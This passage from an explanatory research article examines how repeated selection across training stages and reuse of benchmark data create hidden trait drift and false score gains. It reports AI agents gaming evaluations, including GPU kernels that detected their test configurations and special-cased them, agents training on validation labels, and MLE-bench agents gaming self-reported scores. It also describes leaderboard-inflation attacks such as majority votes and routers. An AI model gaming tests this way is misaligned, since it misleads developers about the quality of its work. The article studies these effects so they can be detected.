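where $S$ lists how far the selected parents differ from the average in each observed trait, $P$ contains the variances and covariances of the observed traits, and $G$ contains those of the heritable parts.

If the breeder selects only on trait 1, the change in trait 2 is $R_2 = (G_{21}/P_{11})\,S_1$. With a covariance $G_{21}$ of 0.3, a variance $P_{11}$ of 1 and selected parents that average $S_1 = 1.766$ above the mean, trait 2 shifts by 0.53, the same as at one stage of the pipeline. The formula relies on heritable values being normally distributed, as the calculation above relied on normal scores.

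*The genetic correlation between feed conversion ratio and growth rate* models a fish-breeding programme that selects only for growth. Feed conversion, the amount of feed a fish needs per kilogram of growth, changed more when its genetic correlation with growth was stronger. Growth improved by the same amount at every correlation, so a breeder who looked only at growth could not have told how much feed conversion had changed. Similarly, developers cannot tell from a model's progress on benchmarks how much an unmeasured trait has changed.

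That change in fish was welcome because using less feed per kilogram saves money. But American Holstein dairy cattle became less fertile over 40 years of selection for milk production, a change breeders had not intended. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* found 234 regions of the genome with signs of selection, 125 of which contained or lay near genes known to affect fertility. This fits a correlated response, though nearness alone doesn't prove that those genes caused the decline.

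van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, describe a wider pattern in livestock, in which breeding goals centred on growth and neglected fertility, health and welfare. Turkeys are another example. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* links rapid weight gain to weak bones and tendons. It warns that breeders who stress productivity can cause such problems unless they take the correlations between traits into account.

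A breeder usually compares today's animals with the original population, whose spread is fixed, so the correlated response grows in proportion to the number of generations. The pipeline example instead compares the selected model with random pipelines of the same length. Those pipelines also drift apart as stages accumulate, so the response relative to their spread grows only as $\sqrt K$. This is the right comparison for judging whether selection has made a model unusual, but users who suffer from a fault care about its absolute size, which grows as $K$.

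### Repeated selection from the same pool

The additive model assumes that every stage brings new candidates with fresh variation. But developers sometimes apply several tests in turn to the same candidates. For example, a developer might keep the quarter of checkpoints with the lowest loss and run expensive benchmarks only on those. The statistician William Cochran worked out the theory of this multi-stage selection in 1951. Plant breeders select this way when they try many varieties in small plots and move only the better ones to larger trials.

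Later cuts gain less here because the first cut removes much of the variation they depend on. If scores are normal, the top quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Among these survivors, the score's standard deviation falls to 0.49 of its original value, and its distribution is no longer normal. Keeping the top quarter of them by the same score leaves the top sixteenth of the original pool, which averages 1.97 original standard deviations above the original mean. Two stages with fresh candidates and equal variation would have given 1.27 + 1.27 = 2.54.

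A second test adds more when it measures something the first one missed. If its errors are unrelated to the first test's, it can eliminate candidates that passed by luck, while a test with the same bias will let them through again. In training, a new hyperparameter sweep is closer to the additive model because it creates new candidates. A series of tests on finished models is closer to Cochran's model.

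### Berkson's paradox

Selection also distorts the evidence a developer might use to estimate these correlations. Two qualities that are unrelated among all candidates can appear negatively correlated among those that passed. The statistician Joseph Berkson described this effect, now called Berkson's paradox, in hospital patients in 1946. Diabetes and gallbladder inflammation can each put a person in hospital, so a patient without one is more likely to have the other.

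Suppose that half of all candidate models are capable, half are honest, and the two qualities are unrelated. Each model must pass two tests. On each test, a model with both qualities has a 90% chance of passing, a model with only one has a 70% chance, and a model with neither has a 10% chance. If luck on one test is independent of luck on the other, the chances of passing both are 81%, 49% and 1%, respectively.

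Of the capable models that pass both, 81 / (81 + 49), or 62%, are honest. Of the less capable models that pass both, 49 / (49 + 1), or 98%, are honest. In the full pool, half of each group is honest, but someone who studied only the models that passed would conclude that capability reduces honesty.

Passing two tests does not always have this effect. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, proved exactly when it does. Write $p_{11}$ for the chance of passing with both qualities, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ for the chances with one, and $p_{00}$ for the chance with neither. For two qualities that are unrelated in the full pool, the association among models that pass has the same sign as

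$$p_{00}\,p_{11} - p_{10}\,p_{01}.$$

In the example this is 0.01 × 0.81 − 0.49 × 0.49 = −0.23, so the qualities look opposed. This is because one can largely make up for the lack of the other.

Now suppose one test measures only capability and the other only honesty, and that a model has a 90% chance of passing each test if it has the relevant quality and a 30% chance if it lacks it. The four chances of passing both tests become 81%, 27%, 27% and 9%, and the expression is exactly 0. Among models that pass both, 75% are honest whether they are capable or not. The paradox now appears among models that fail at least one test, where 21% of the capable models and 45% of the less capable ones are honest. Nguyen and colleagues also proved that if both qualities help a model to pass, the false trade-off must appear in at least one of the two groups.

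When a developer ranks candidates by their average score over many benchmarks, strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another, so apparent trade-offs among the winners may come from the selection itself. The best estimate of the correlation between a metric and an unmeasured trait uses all the candidates at a stage, including the losers. Outsiders usually can't make this estimate because they see only the released models.

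### Where additivity fails

Gains from separate choices sometimes accumulate. freeCodeCamp describes the roughly 20 changes from Karpathy's experiment as stacking, and Kahn reports that training became 11% faster when Karpathy applied them together to a larger model. This is evidence that improvements can build up and carry over to a larger model. But the agent tried new changes on code that already contained the earlier ones, so the result does not show that the effects of 20 changes tested separately would add up in the same way.

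A larger sum can also be worse when a trait has an optimum. For example, a model needs enough caution to refuse dangerous requests, but not so much that it refuses too often to be useful. Suppose the ideal level of caution is 3 stage standard deviations above the average pipeline. If all four stages reward more caution, the first winner brings the total to 1.77, a clear improvement. The second brings it to 3.53, slightly past the ideal, and the fourth to 7.06. The finished model is then further from the ideal than an average random pipeline would have been. A joint search over the 65,536 combinations would help here, because many of them lie close to 3.

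Searching for the best combination is harder than making each choice separately. Zuk proved that the search is NP-hard even for a single trait with an optimum and two options per chromosome, so no known method solves every case quickly. Typical cases are much easier, and a simple method that changes one chromosome at a time found good solutions in simulations. In another simulation, where the goal was to keep five traits from failing a threshold, choosing by chromosome gained about three times as much as choosing whole genomes. The additive formula overestimated this somewhat, predicting 3.89 times as much.

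Those simulations still assumed that the chromosomes' contributions to the traits simply add up. Zuk warns that the gain could be smaller when genes on different chromosomes change one another's effects. The training equivalent is an interaction between stages, such as a learning rate that works well only with a particular data mixture.

Correlations can also change during selection. In one scenario of the dairy cattle simulation in *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures*, every gene variant favoured both milk and fertility, but the correlation between the two traits still fell from about 0.65 to 0.34 over 50 generations. If a metric's correlation with an unmeasured trait started at 0.3 and fell steadily by the same proportion over 25 stages, the trait would shift by about 2.0 standard deviations, instead of 2.65 with a constant correlation.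 A correlation could also strengthen, and a developer who measured it only at the start would not know about either change.

Adding up gains is least reliable at the extremes that repeated selection reaches. *Prediction of expected genetic variation within groups of offspring* added up the effects of the best available version of every inherited stretch of chromosome in a dairy population. The resulting hypothetical cow was 32 genetic standard deviations above the average for protein yield, while offspring of the two best real animals would average 4.8. No such cow exists, so nobody can check whether the effects would still add up. Similarly, selecting among 16 candidates at each of 25 stages would put a model 8.8 standard deviations above the average pipeline, and no developer could build enough random pipelines to test whether a model that far out behaves as predicted.

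## Reusing the same evaluation data from stage to stage

The calculations so far assumed that every stage has its own metric with fresh errors. In practice, developers often use one benchmark suite for several successive choices, as the German and English model's developers did when choosing its checkpoint and merges. *Adaptive reuse* means reusing evaluation data for choices that depend on earlier results from the same data.

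Reusing the same evaluation questions makes the final score harder to trust. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, the winner scored 2.50, of which 1.25 was true value and 1.25 was luck. Suppose a developer makes four such choices and scores every model on the same questions. A model that happens to suit those questions may keep that advantage after further training, so the luck can pass from each winner to the models built on it. If all the luck carries over, the finished model scores 4 × 2.50 = 10.0 but has a true value of 5.0. If the developer switches to new questions for the fourth choice, the luck from the first three no longer counts and the finished model scores about 6.25. The true value is 5.0 either way, so in this simple model reuse hides how much of the progress was luck but doesn't lead to worse choices.

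A false gain here is a rise in score that would disappear on new questions of the same kind. Shared bias is a different problem, because new questions with the same flaw would not reveal it.

### Three sources of false gains

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions with two possible answers each, and every candidate guesses at random. Each candidate has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

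Picking the best candidate within a round produces a false gain through the winner's curse. The best of 16 guessers scores 50.9% on average. Testing over many rounds increases the false gain. After 25 rounds with 16 new guessers each, the best of all 400 scores about 51.5%. Another 400 guessers would add only about 0.1 percentage points. The developer can easily correct for both effects if the list of candidates is fixed in advance, because the likely error then depends only on the number of candidates.

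That correction fails once a developer or script uses the scores from one round to build the next candidates, because those candidates then contain information about the particular questions in the test. A developer can use the same 400 guessers to build a candidate that scores about 56.3%.

### A majority vote of random guessers

On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, contestants submit predictions for a hidden test set and see their scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an attacker can climb this leaderboard without looking at the data.

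The attacker starts with 1,000 classifiers that label the 10,000 items by coin flip. The best of them scores about 51.6%, which is 3.24 standard deviations above the average. To do better, the attacker uses all 1,000 scores. If a classifier scored below half, the attacker flips all its answers, so a score of 49.7% becomes 50.3%. After flipping, the classifiers score 50.4% on average.

For each item, the attacker then submits the answer that most of the 1,000 classifiers give. Correct votes outnumber wrong ones by about 8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the majority is right on about 60% of the items. On fresh items, the classifiers are still coin flips, so the majority's true accuracy is 50%.

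For $k$ classifiers and $n$ items, with $k$ well below $n$, the vote scores about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

| Random classifiers tested | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt's version is slightly weaker because it discards the classifiers that score below half instead of flipping them. With 1,000 classifiers, it scores about 57%. In both versions only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the score.

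Developers do something slightly similar when they average the checkpoints that scored best on a benchmark and then report the averaged model's score on the same benchmark. Based on the table, this seems to add little to the winner's curse when there are about ten checkpoints. The difference becomes serious with hundreds of evaluations, which automated research can easily run.

### Adaptive data analysis

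Statisticians had long known about a related problem called Freedman's paradox. An analyst starts with many variables that have nothing to do with an outcome, keeps the ones that seem related to it, and uses the same data to fit a model to them. Standard tests then show significant relationships. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the significance levels don't account for all the analyses the analyst could have chosen to run or leave out.

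Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a holdout doesn't prevent overfitting if the analyst keeps consulting it. They generated a training set and a holdout of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 random attributes and random labels. The analyst selected 500 attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined them in a simple classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50% because the labels were random. The example is more worrying than a deliberate attack because checking each attribute on the holdout looks like good practice.

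Dwork and colleagues describe such an analysis as a chain of steps, each of which uses the same dataset and the results of earlier steps. Each step may be reliable on fresh data, but from the second step on, the input already depends on the dataset, so the guarantees for the separate steps no longer apply. A pipeline whose stages share a benchmark has the same problem. Dwork and colleagues also designed a holdout that can be reused much more because it adds noise and limits its answers.

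Any such design has a limit. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, and Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, together showed that no efficient procedure can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen queries about $n$ data points. For a test with 10,000 questions, that is 100 million queries, and the proof assumes an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data. Developers are unlikely to come near this limit. They are more likely to run into trouble because most benchmarks have no protection and return the exact score, in which case 1,000 queries can produce the ten-point false gain above.

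### The Ladder

To fix leaderboards, Blum and Hardt propose releasing less information. Their mechanism, the Ladder, compares each submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old best again, and the contestant learns only that the submission did not beat it by that margin.

This defeats the majority vote because random submissions seldom set records. Among 1,000 of them, only seven or eight would be expected to beat all earlier ones, even if no margin were required, so the attacker has only those few to combine. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard became badly wrong, while the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce for the best of the same number of random submissions.

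They also proved that the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. The proof relies on the small number of possible records. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so if each record must beat the last by at least one percentage point, there can be at most about 100 records. A short list of which submissions set records and what they scored is then enough to describe the whole history of the competition.

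*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder needs a million test items to guarantee an error of 0.01, though it adds that the Ladder may do better in practice. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that still works. The attacker tests features one at a time and keeps each one that makes the displayed score jump. In the paper's example, all ten selected features matched the hidden answers only by chance. Automated research loops similarly try one change after another and keep those that raise the score.

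Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition. Its ranking was very close to the ordinary one, and there was little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who look only for clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule, which would explain why reuse is often harmless.

### How many bits an evaluation reveals

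The argument about short histories applies beyond leaderboards. Suppose that everything a developer learns from the evaluation data fits into $b$ bits, or $b$ yes-or-no answers. There are then at most $2^b$ possible histories, and each leads to one finished model. The developer has in effect chosen among at most $2^b$ models that were fixed before anyone looked at the data. Ordinary statistics can handle such a choice, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the score is wrong by no more than

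$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The following table uses $\delta = 0.05$.

| Bits | Example | Largest error, 10,000 questions | Largest error, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One model, scored once | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 16 | Four choices among 16 candidates | 2.7 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 25 choices among 16 candidates | 6.0 points | 27 points |
| 1,000 | Whether each of 1,000 classifiers beat 50% | 18.7 points | 83 points |

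If the scripts in a four-stage pipeline pass on only the identity of each winner, reusing a large benchmark four times at most doubles the possible error compared with using it once. If people instead read the full table of scores and design the next candidates around it, the bound rises to 17 points, because a score on 10,000 questions can carry about 13 bits and 64 scores can carry up to about 850.

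These are upper limits, and the actual error is usually far smaller. But in the worst case, the error does depend on the number of bits. The majority vote uses 1,000 bits, because the attacker only needs to know whether each classifier beat 50%. It gains 10 points, while the formula's upper limit is 18.7.

### Reuse with little overfitting

The best-known evidence that reuse is harmless comes from 2019, when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two long-used collections of labelled images, by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). But models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. If years of reuse had produced mostly false gains, much of that progress should have disappeared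 on the new tests. The drops more likely occurred because the new images were somewhat harder or different. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Later research offers several explanations. Models trained for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them vary much less than a thousand random guessers. Tasks with more labels also have a smaller worst-case false gain, as Feldman et al. (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, while many language-model benchmarks have four answer options.

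Fregonara and colleagues tested deliberate misuse of the test set. For each of 40 combinations of a model design and a benchmark, they ran a search 30 times, trying 30 random hyperparameter settings each time, for a total of 36,000 trained models. They then picked the best setting from each search twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score raised the average test score in every combination, by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small set of sentence pairs.

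The two methods scored the same in 48% of the CIFAR-10 searches, almost always because they picked the same setting, but in only 13% of the MRPC searches, where the evaluation sets were smaller. Both methods ranked the model designs in the same order on three benchmarks, and on the other two only one pair of adjacent designs swapped places. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the selected CIFAR-10 settings on new images, tuning on the test set no longer gave an advantage.

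They conclude that the practice is fairly benign if everyone does it. It is less benign if only some do, since the second-best design on MRPC scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, which would have beaten the best design's 86.2% without such tuning. The experiment covers only the first source of false gains because it used random search, which ignores earlier scores. It doesn't show what happens when a person or an AI agent learns from those scores.

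### Agents whose strategies fit into 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied candidate models shaped by earlier evaluation results. They gave an AI agent (a version of Claude Opus) a training script and let it improve a model for up to several hundred rounds, showing it the model's validation score after each one. The eight datasets included census records, images, text and human preferences between answers.

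The agent's scores on the validation set stayed close to its scores on a holdout set it never saw. Bertran and colleagues suspected that this was because successful strategies are simple to describe. To test this, they had a second agent compress each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, giving details such as the type of network, the learning rate and the batch size. A third agent then had to rebuild the model from the prompt and the training data, without the validation data.

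It succeeded for 38 of 41 strategies, and the three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. One language-modelling strategy differed from the defaults in about 30 settings, yet 16 tokens were enough to reproduce its performance, which collapsed only at 8 tokens. A strategy that exploited chance features of thousands of validation examples could hardly have fitted into so little text.

The standard for success was loose, however, because the rebuilt model could be up to 5% worse in relative terms and still pass. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, agents with an empty prompt scored 91.1% and the best model in a related experiment scored about 94%, so an empty prompt would probably have passed. The result on synthetic gene data is more convincing because all four compressed prompts passed, even though an empty prompt scored 61.8% and the best model in the related experiment scored about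 75%.

In that related experiment, Bertran and colleagues restricted the feedback instead of the output. After each round, the agent learned only whether the new model had beaten the best so far, which is a one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight datasets, these agents matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores. For the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues had limited the agents in advance to 50 rounds and 7 improvements, which allows about 14 million possible histories, or 24 bits. The resulting guaranteed margins of error were about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

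They also checked that their method could detect overfitting by telling agents to maximise validation performance at all costs and letting them read the validation examples and labels. In some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better in relative terms than the holdout result, because the agents had trained on the validation data. Agents given a 128-token prompt could not reproduce any of these 38 results, and they also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

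The 38 cases provide little evidence about how often reuse causes overfitting, because the agents could copy the answers. They do show that the compression test works when overfitting is blatant, but the test would probably miss a false gain of one or two points.

### GPU kernels that recognised their tests

Another experiment had a much less reassuring result. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three AI models write kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model revised the current best kernel, and a script tested the new version on a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes. If the new version was faster overall and still correct, it became the new best. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final kernel once on a configuration not used in the search.

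The search produced a speedup of at least 5% in 53 cases. In 16 of these (30%), the code did not reach a 5% speedup on the new configuration. Nobody had told the models to game the test, and the instructions asked for code that would work for any configuration.

Gallego examined all 16 failures. In nine, the kernel was fast on the tested configurations and slow on others, usually because the code checked which configuration it was running. In one task, for example, every tested configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2, which made the kernel 8.1 times as fast as the original at that degree but only 0.9 times as fast at degree 3. In two other cases, the code was wrong for the new configuration. In three, the approach suited only the kind of data the search had used. In the remaining two, the hardware was already at its limit, so no speedup was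 possible.

Without these last two harmless cases, the failure rate is 26%. Some of the apparent successes were also suspect, because the descriptions of three tasks had accidentally revealed the final configuration and four winning kernels contained a branch written for it. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the search, these branches disappeared. One kernel that had run at 2.3 times the original speed on the final test now ran at 0.7 times.

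The experiment is small, with one type of chip and usually one search per task and model, so the 30% is only a rough estimate. The other 37 speedups carried over, and some were very large. Still, the cause of the failures is clear from the code, and the formula for bits explains why the developer could not have detected them from the scores. With three configurations and ten rounds, even one bit of feedback per round allows an error larger than the whole range of possible scores. Gallego calculates that guaranteeing an error within a tenth of that range would take about 530 configurations with one bit per round, and about 67,000 with the detailed feedback the models received.

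Gallego also proved that one-bit comparisons are enough to produce a false gain that grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$ if candidates can recognise test cases and behave differently on each. A program can do this with an "if" statement, but random search over learning rates cannot produce such candidates.

### Feedback on several criteria

The Ladder protects a leaderboard that has a single ranking. Language models usually receive separate scores for areas such as mathematics, coding and safety, and different users care about different combinations. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) found that this weakens the protection, because a model that sets no overall record can still be the best for some combination of criteria. Many more submissions therefore produce informative feedback.

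They proved how large a test set must be to track the best score for every possible weighting of $d$ criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows only with $\log k$, as it does for the Ladder. But it rises exponentially with $d$, and once $d$ reaches some multiple of $\log k$, the test set must grow as $\sqrt{k}$, the same rate as for answering every adaptive query. Ettinger and colleagues used 43 tasks for their decisions about Olmo 3, which is about six times the logarithm of 1,000 submissions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the theorem doesn't specify the multiple. The theorem also doesn't apply to a developer who always uses the same average of the 43 tasks.

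Allouah and Duchi then attacked four real language-model benchmarks. Random answers to open-ended questions are almost never right, so voting over them would not work. Instead, they built thousands of routers, programs that choose which of two existing models answers each question. These routers chose at random, and a final router followed the majority vote of those selected using the leaderboard's feedback.

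In one version, the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it showed a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten all of those scores. A false winner was a final router that came first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. Averaged over the four benchmarks, false winners appeared in 49% of trials with overall records and in 95% with scores for each task. The final router never came first on the held-out questions.

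Requiring a margin helped much more when there was only one ranking. With a half-point margin on one benchmark, the rate was 8% for overall records and 67% for scores by task. These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, so they show what richer feedback makes possible. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

### The gap on MLE-bench

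MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. An agent typically builds many solutions, scores them on validation data and submits the one that looks best. The final score comes from a separate test set. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that the share of competitions in which agents win medals would rise by 9 to 13 percentage points if agents chose their submissions by test score.

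*AIRA_2* gives two reasons for the gap. Some agents game the validation scores they report themselves, and all of them use the same validation data to improve their solutions and to choose the final one. Noise in running the experiments also distorts the scores.

Better validation could probably recover only part of those 9 to 13 points, because choosing by test score benefits from luck on the test set, as it did in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment. Medals also depend on thresholds, so a small difference in score can decide whether a solution earns one. Agents often design their own validation, which makes scores hard to compare. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that the gap may grow with the number of different validation methods among an agent's solutions, rather than with the number of solutions, but it did not test this. If that is right, much of the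 gap comes from inconsistent measurement and less of it from reuse.

### Why the results differ

The number of rounds does not explain the difference. Bertran and colleagues' agents ran for up to several hundred rounds without noticeable overfitting, while kernels went wrong within 15 rounds. The ability to write code doesn't explain it either, because the agents in both experiments wrote code.

| Search | Feedback | Could a candidate treat test cases differently? | Outcome |
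|---|---|---|---|
| Fregonara and colleagues, random settings | One score per setting | No | False gains of about 0.1 to 1.6 points on three benchmarks |
| Bertran and colleagues, normal access | One score or one bit per round, from thousands of examples | Hardly, since the agent never saw them | Validation and holdout results stayed close |
| Bertran and colleagues, full access | The examples and their labels | Yes, by training on them | Overfitting at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
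| Gallego, kernels | Detailed results on a few configurations | Yes, by checking the configuration | 16 of 53 speedups did not carry over |
| Allouah and Duchi, routers | Overall records, or scores by task | Yes, by choosing a model for each question | False winners in 49% or 95% of trials |

The two groups differ mainly in whether a candidate could treat particular test cases differently. A learning rate changes a model's behaviour on all questions at once, so tuning it is a poor way to exploit luck on a few of them, whereas a router or a kernel can respond to each case separately. The number of test cases also matters, because chance effects average out over 20,000 examples but not over three configurations. Consistent with this, Schneider and colleagues found that more data made overtuning rarer.

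By this standard, most choices in a training pipeline belong in the harmless group. Hyperparameters, checkpoints and merges affect the whole model. Data selection is more flexible. A mixture of 24 sources has few adjustable numbers, but a method such as BETR, which picks individual documents for their resemblance to benchmark questions, can target a benchmark much more precisely. An AI agent that controls the training code can be more precise still if it knows the questions, and many benchmarks' questions are public. Bertran and colleagues' reassuring result depends on the agent having had no access to the validation examples.

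None of these experiments followed one benchmark through all four stages or through several generations of models. Fregonara and colleagues point out that their estimates cover a single search, while false gains on a public benchmark can build up as many groups reuse it. The 2019 studies cover years of reuse by many groups, but mostly by people who compared image classifiers on a single accuracy score. The kernel search is closer than those studies to the situation of a developer who changes which of 43 tasks matter most from one stage to the next and lets an agent read the failed questions in between.

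## Behaviour that no single stage would have chosen

The strongest claim about stacked choices is that a finished model can behave in a way that none of its training stages would have selected. This claim needs an exact definition to be testable, because almost any fault in a model has several causes.

Take a pipeline with $K$ stages. Let $d_k$ be the default option at stage $k$, such as the setting used for the developer's previous model, and let $c_k$ be the candidate that the stage's metric would pick if every other stage stayed at its default. A behaviour counts if the finished model shows it but none of the $K$ single-change models

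$$(d_1,\dots,d_{k-1},\;c_k,\;d_{k+1},\dots,d_K)$$

does, and neither does the model built entirely from defaults. If the checkpoint metric would have picked a flattering checkpoint by itself, the flattery doesn't count, however much the other stages added to it.

Checking this for four stages takes five extra training runs, which is affordable only for fairly small models. The developer also has to decide in advance how much of a trait counts as the behaviour. Otherwise, they could always set the threshold just below the finished model's level and claim that no single stage crossed it. The defaults matter too, because a trait that built up over three generations of models will already be present in the defaults for the fourth.

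A behaviour that no single stage would have chosen can arise in three ways. Small shifts can add up past a threshold, as four shifts of 0.53 would pass a threshold of 2 in the additive model. Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Or one stage's output, used as the next stage's input, can change which candidate scores best on the later metric or what effect the same training has. This third case is also an interaction in the mathematical sense, but it is harder to test for. A developer can find a bad pair of settings by trying them together, but testing a changed starting point may require rerunning the whole later stage, including its selection.

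### Two improvements that do harm together

Suppose change A improves a model by 1 point and change B also improves it by 1 point, but a model with both is 2 points worse than the original. A might be a higher learning rate, and B the removal of a penalty that kept training stable. If the effects simply added up, the pair would give +2. The interaction is the difference between the actual result and that sum:

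$$-2 - (1+1) = -4.$$

If two teams test changes A and B separately against the old model, both will report an improvement, but a developer who adopts both changes will get a worse model. Testing in sequence prevents this. A developer who adopts A and then tests B will see the score fall from +1 to −2 and reject B. Karpathy's agent worked this way.

Sequential testing doesn't help if the metric doesn't measure the damage. Suppose A and B together add 2 points to a benchmark, as expected, but honesty falls by 4 points only when both are present. Both changes then pass, whichever is tested first. This meets the definition, because the finished model is less honest than the default, but neither single-change model is.

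Ten changes form 45 pairs and $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations, counting the one with no changes. Testing each change alone takes 10 runs, and testing every pair takes 45 more. These 55 runs would still miss a fault that requires three changes at once. If each pair had an independent 2% chance (an arbitrary figure) of a harmful interaction, the chance of at least one among the 45 pairs would be 60%. The 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found form 190 pairs, which would raise the chance to 98%.

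*No Second Run* (2026) describes a problem in training a language model with 30 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A penalty discourages the router from overloading some experts and neglecting others. In a pilot run, two of the 48 layers became severely unbalanced, though the overall figure for balance looked normal. AI agents searched more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code and 106 hyperparameter fields, and traced the problem to a change in the penalty's code and its interaction with the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. According to the paper, no team could have solved this alone, because each held a different part of the evidence.

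The developers then changed the penalty's strength, the learning rate and the router's optimizer. After 3 trillion tokens, the measure of imbalance in one of the two layers was about 5, compared with more than 14 in the pilot. Because the developers made these changes together, the improvement doesn't prove that the agents had found the right cause. This was also a fault in training, not a behaviour that users would have noticed in conversation.

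### The best candidate as a poor starting point

Developers often use two steps to teach a model to reason. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning (RL) then has it attempt problems and reinforces the attempts that a checker marks correct. In industry, separate teams often run the two steps, and each optimizes its own metric. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model that scores best after SFT is also the best starting point for RL.

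Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models based on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral NeMo (12 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). Some SFT runs differed in how many examples they used and how often they repeated them. Others kept the settings fixed and used different examples, such as the shortest or longest solutions. The researchers then applied the same RL procedure to all models with the same base, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after RL. The experiments took more than a million GPU hours.

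The model with the best SFT score typically did not have the best final score. Training on the same examples eight times instead of twice used four times as much compute and gave a better score after SFT, but a visibly worse one after RL. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved fastest during SFT but finished behind models trained on randomly chosen ones. For Qwen3, SFT substantially raised the score before RL, but the final score stayed flat or fell.

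Among the Llama models, the SFT score explained 43% of the variation in final scores, a correlation of 0.66. If both scores are normally distributed, the candidate with the highest SFT score out of 16 would finish RL 1.16 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.77 for a perfect predictor. Choosing by SFT score is much better than choosing at random, but it gives up about a third of the possible gain.

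Kang and colleagues found better predictors of the final ranking than the ordinary SFT score. They measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in 64 attempts, and how well it predicts unseen worked solutions. The rankings from these measures had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the final ranking, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for the SFT score. Each final score was the best of several runs and checkpoints, so it is also subject to a winner's curse, but no predictor could have reached 0.98 if luck had scrambled the final ranking.

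Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, offer an explanation. They took five checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 3 billion parameters, during SFT, from 1 to 5.8 passes over the data. The model's single-attempt success rate rose from 15.1% to 18.7% over this range. They then trained all five checkpoints with the same RL. At their peaks during RL, the checkpoint with the least SFT solved 80.6% of problems within ten attempts, while the one with the most solved 48.1%.

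Their RL algorithm has the model write eight answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight answers fail, or all eight succeed, the group teaches the model nothing. When each answer succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such a useless group is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8,$$

which exceeds one half once $p$ drops below about 8.3%. Long SFT had made the model's answers more alike, and halfway through RL the success rate of the most heavily trained checkpoint had fallen to 2%. At that rate, about 85% of groups contain only failures.

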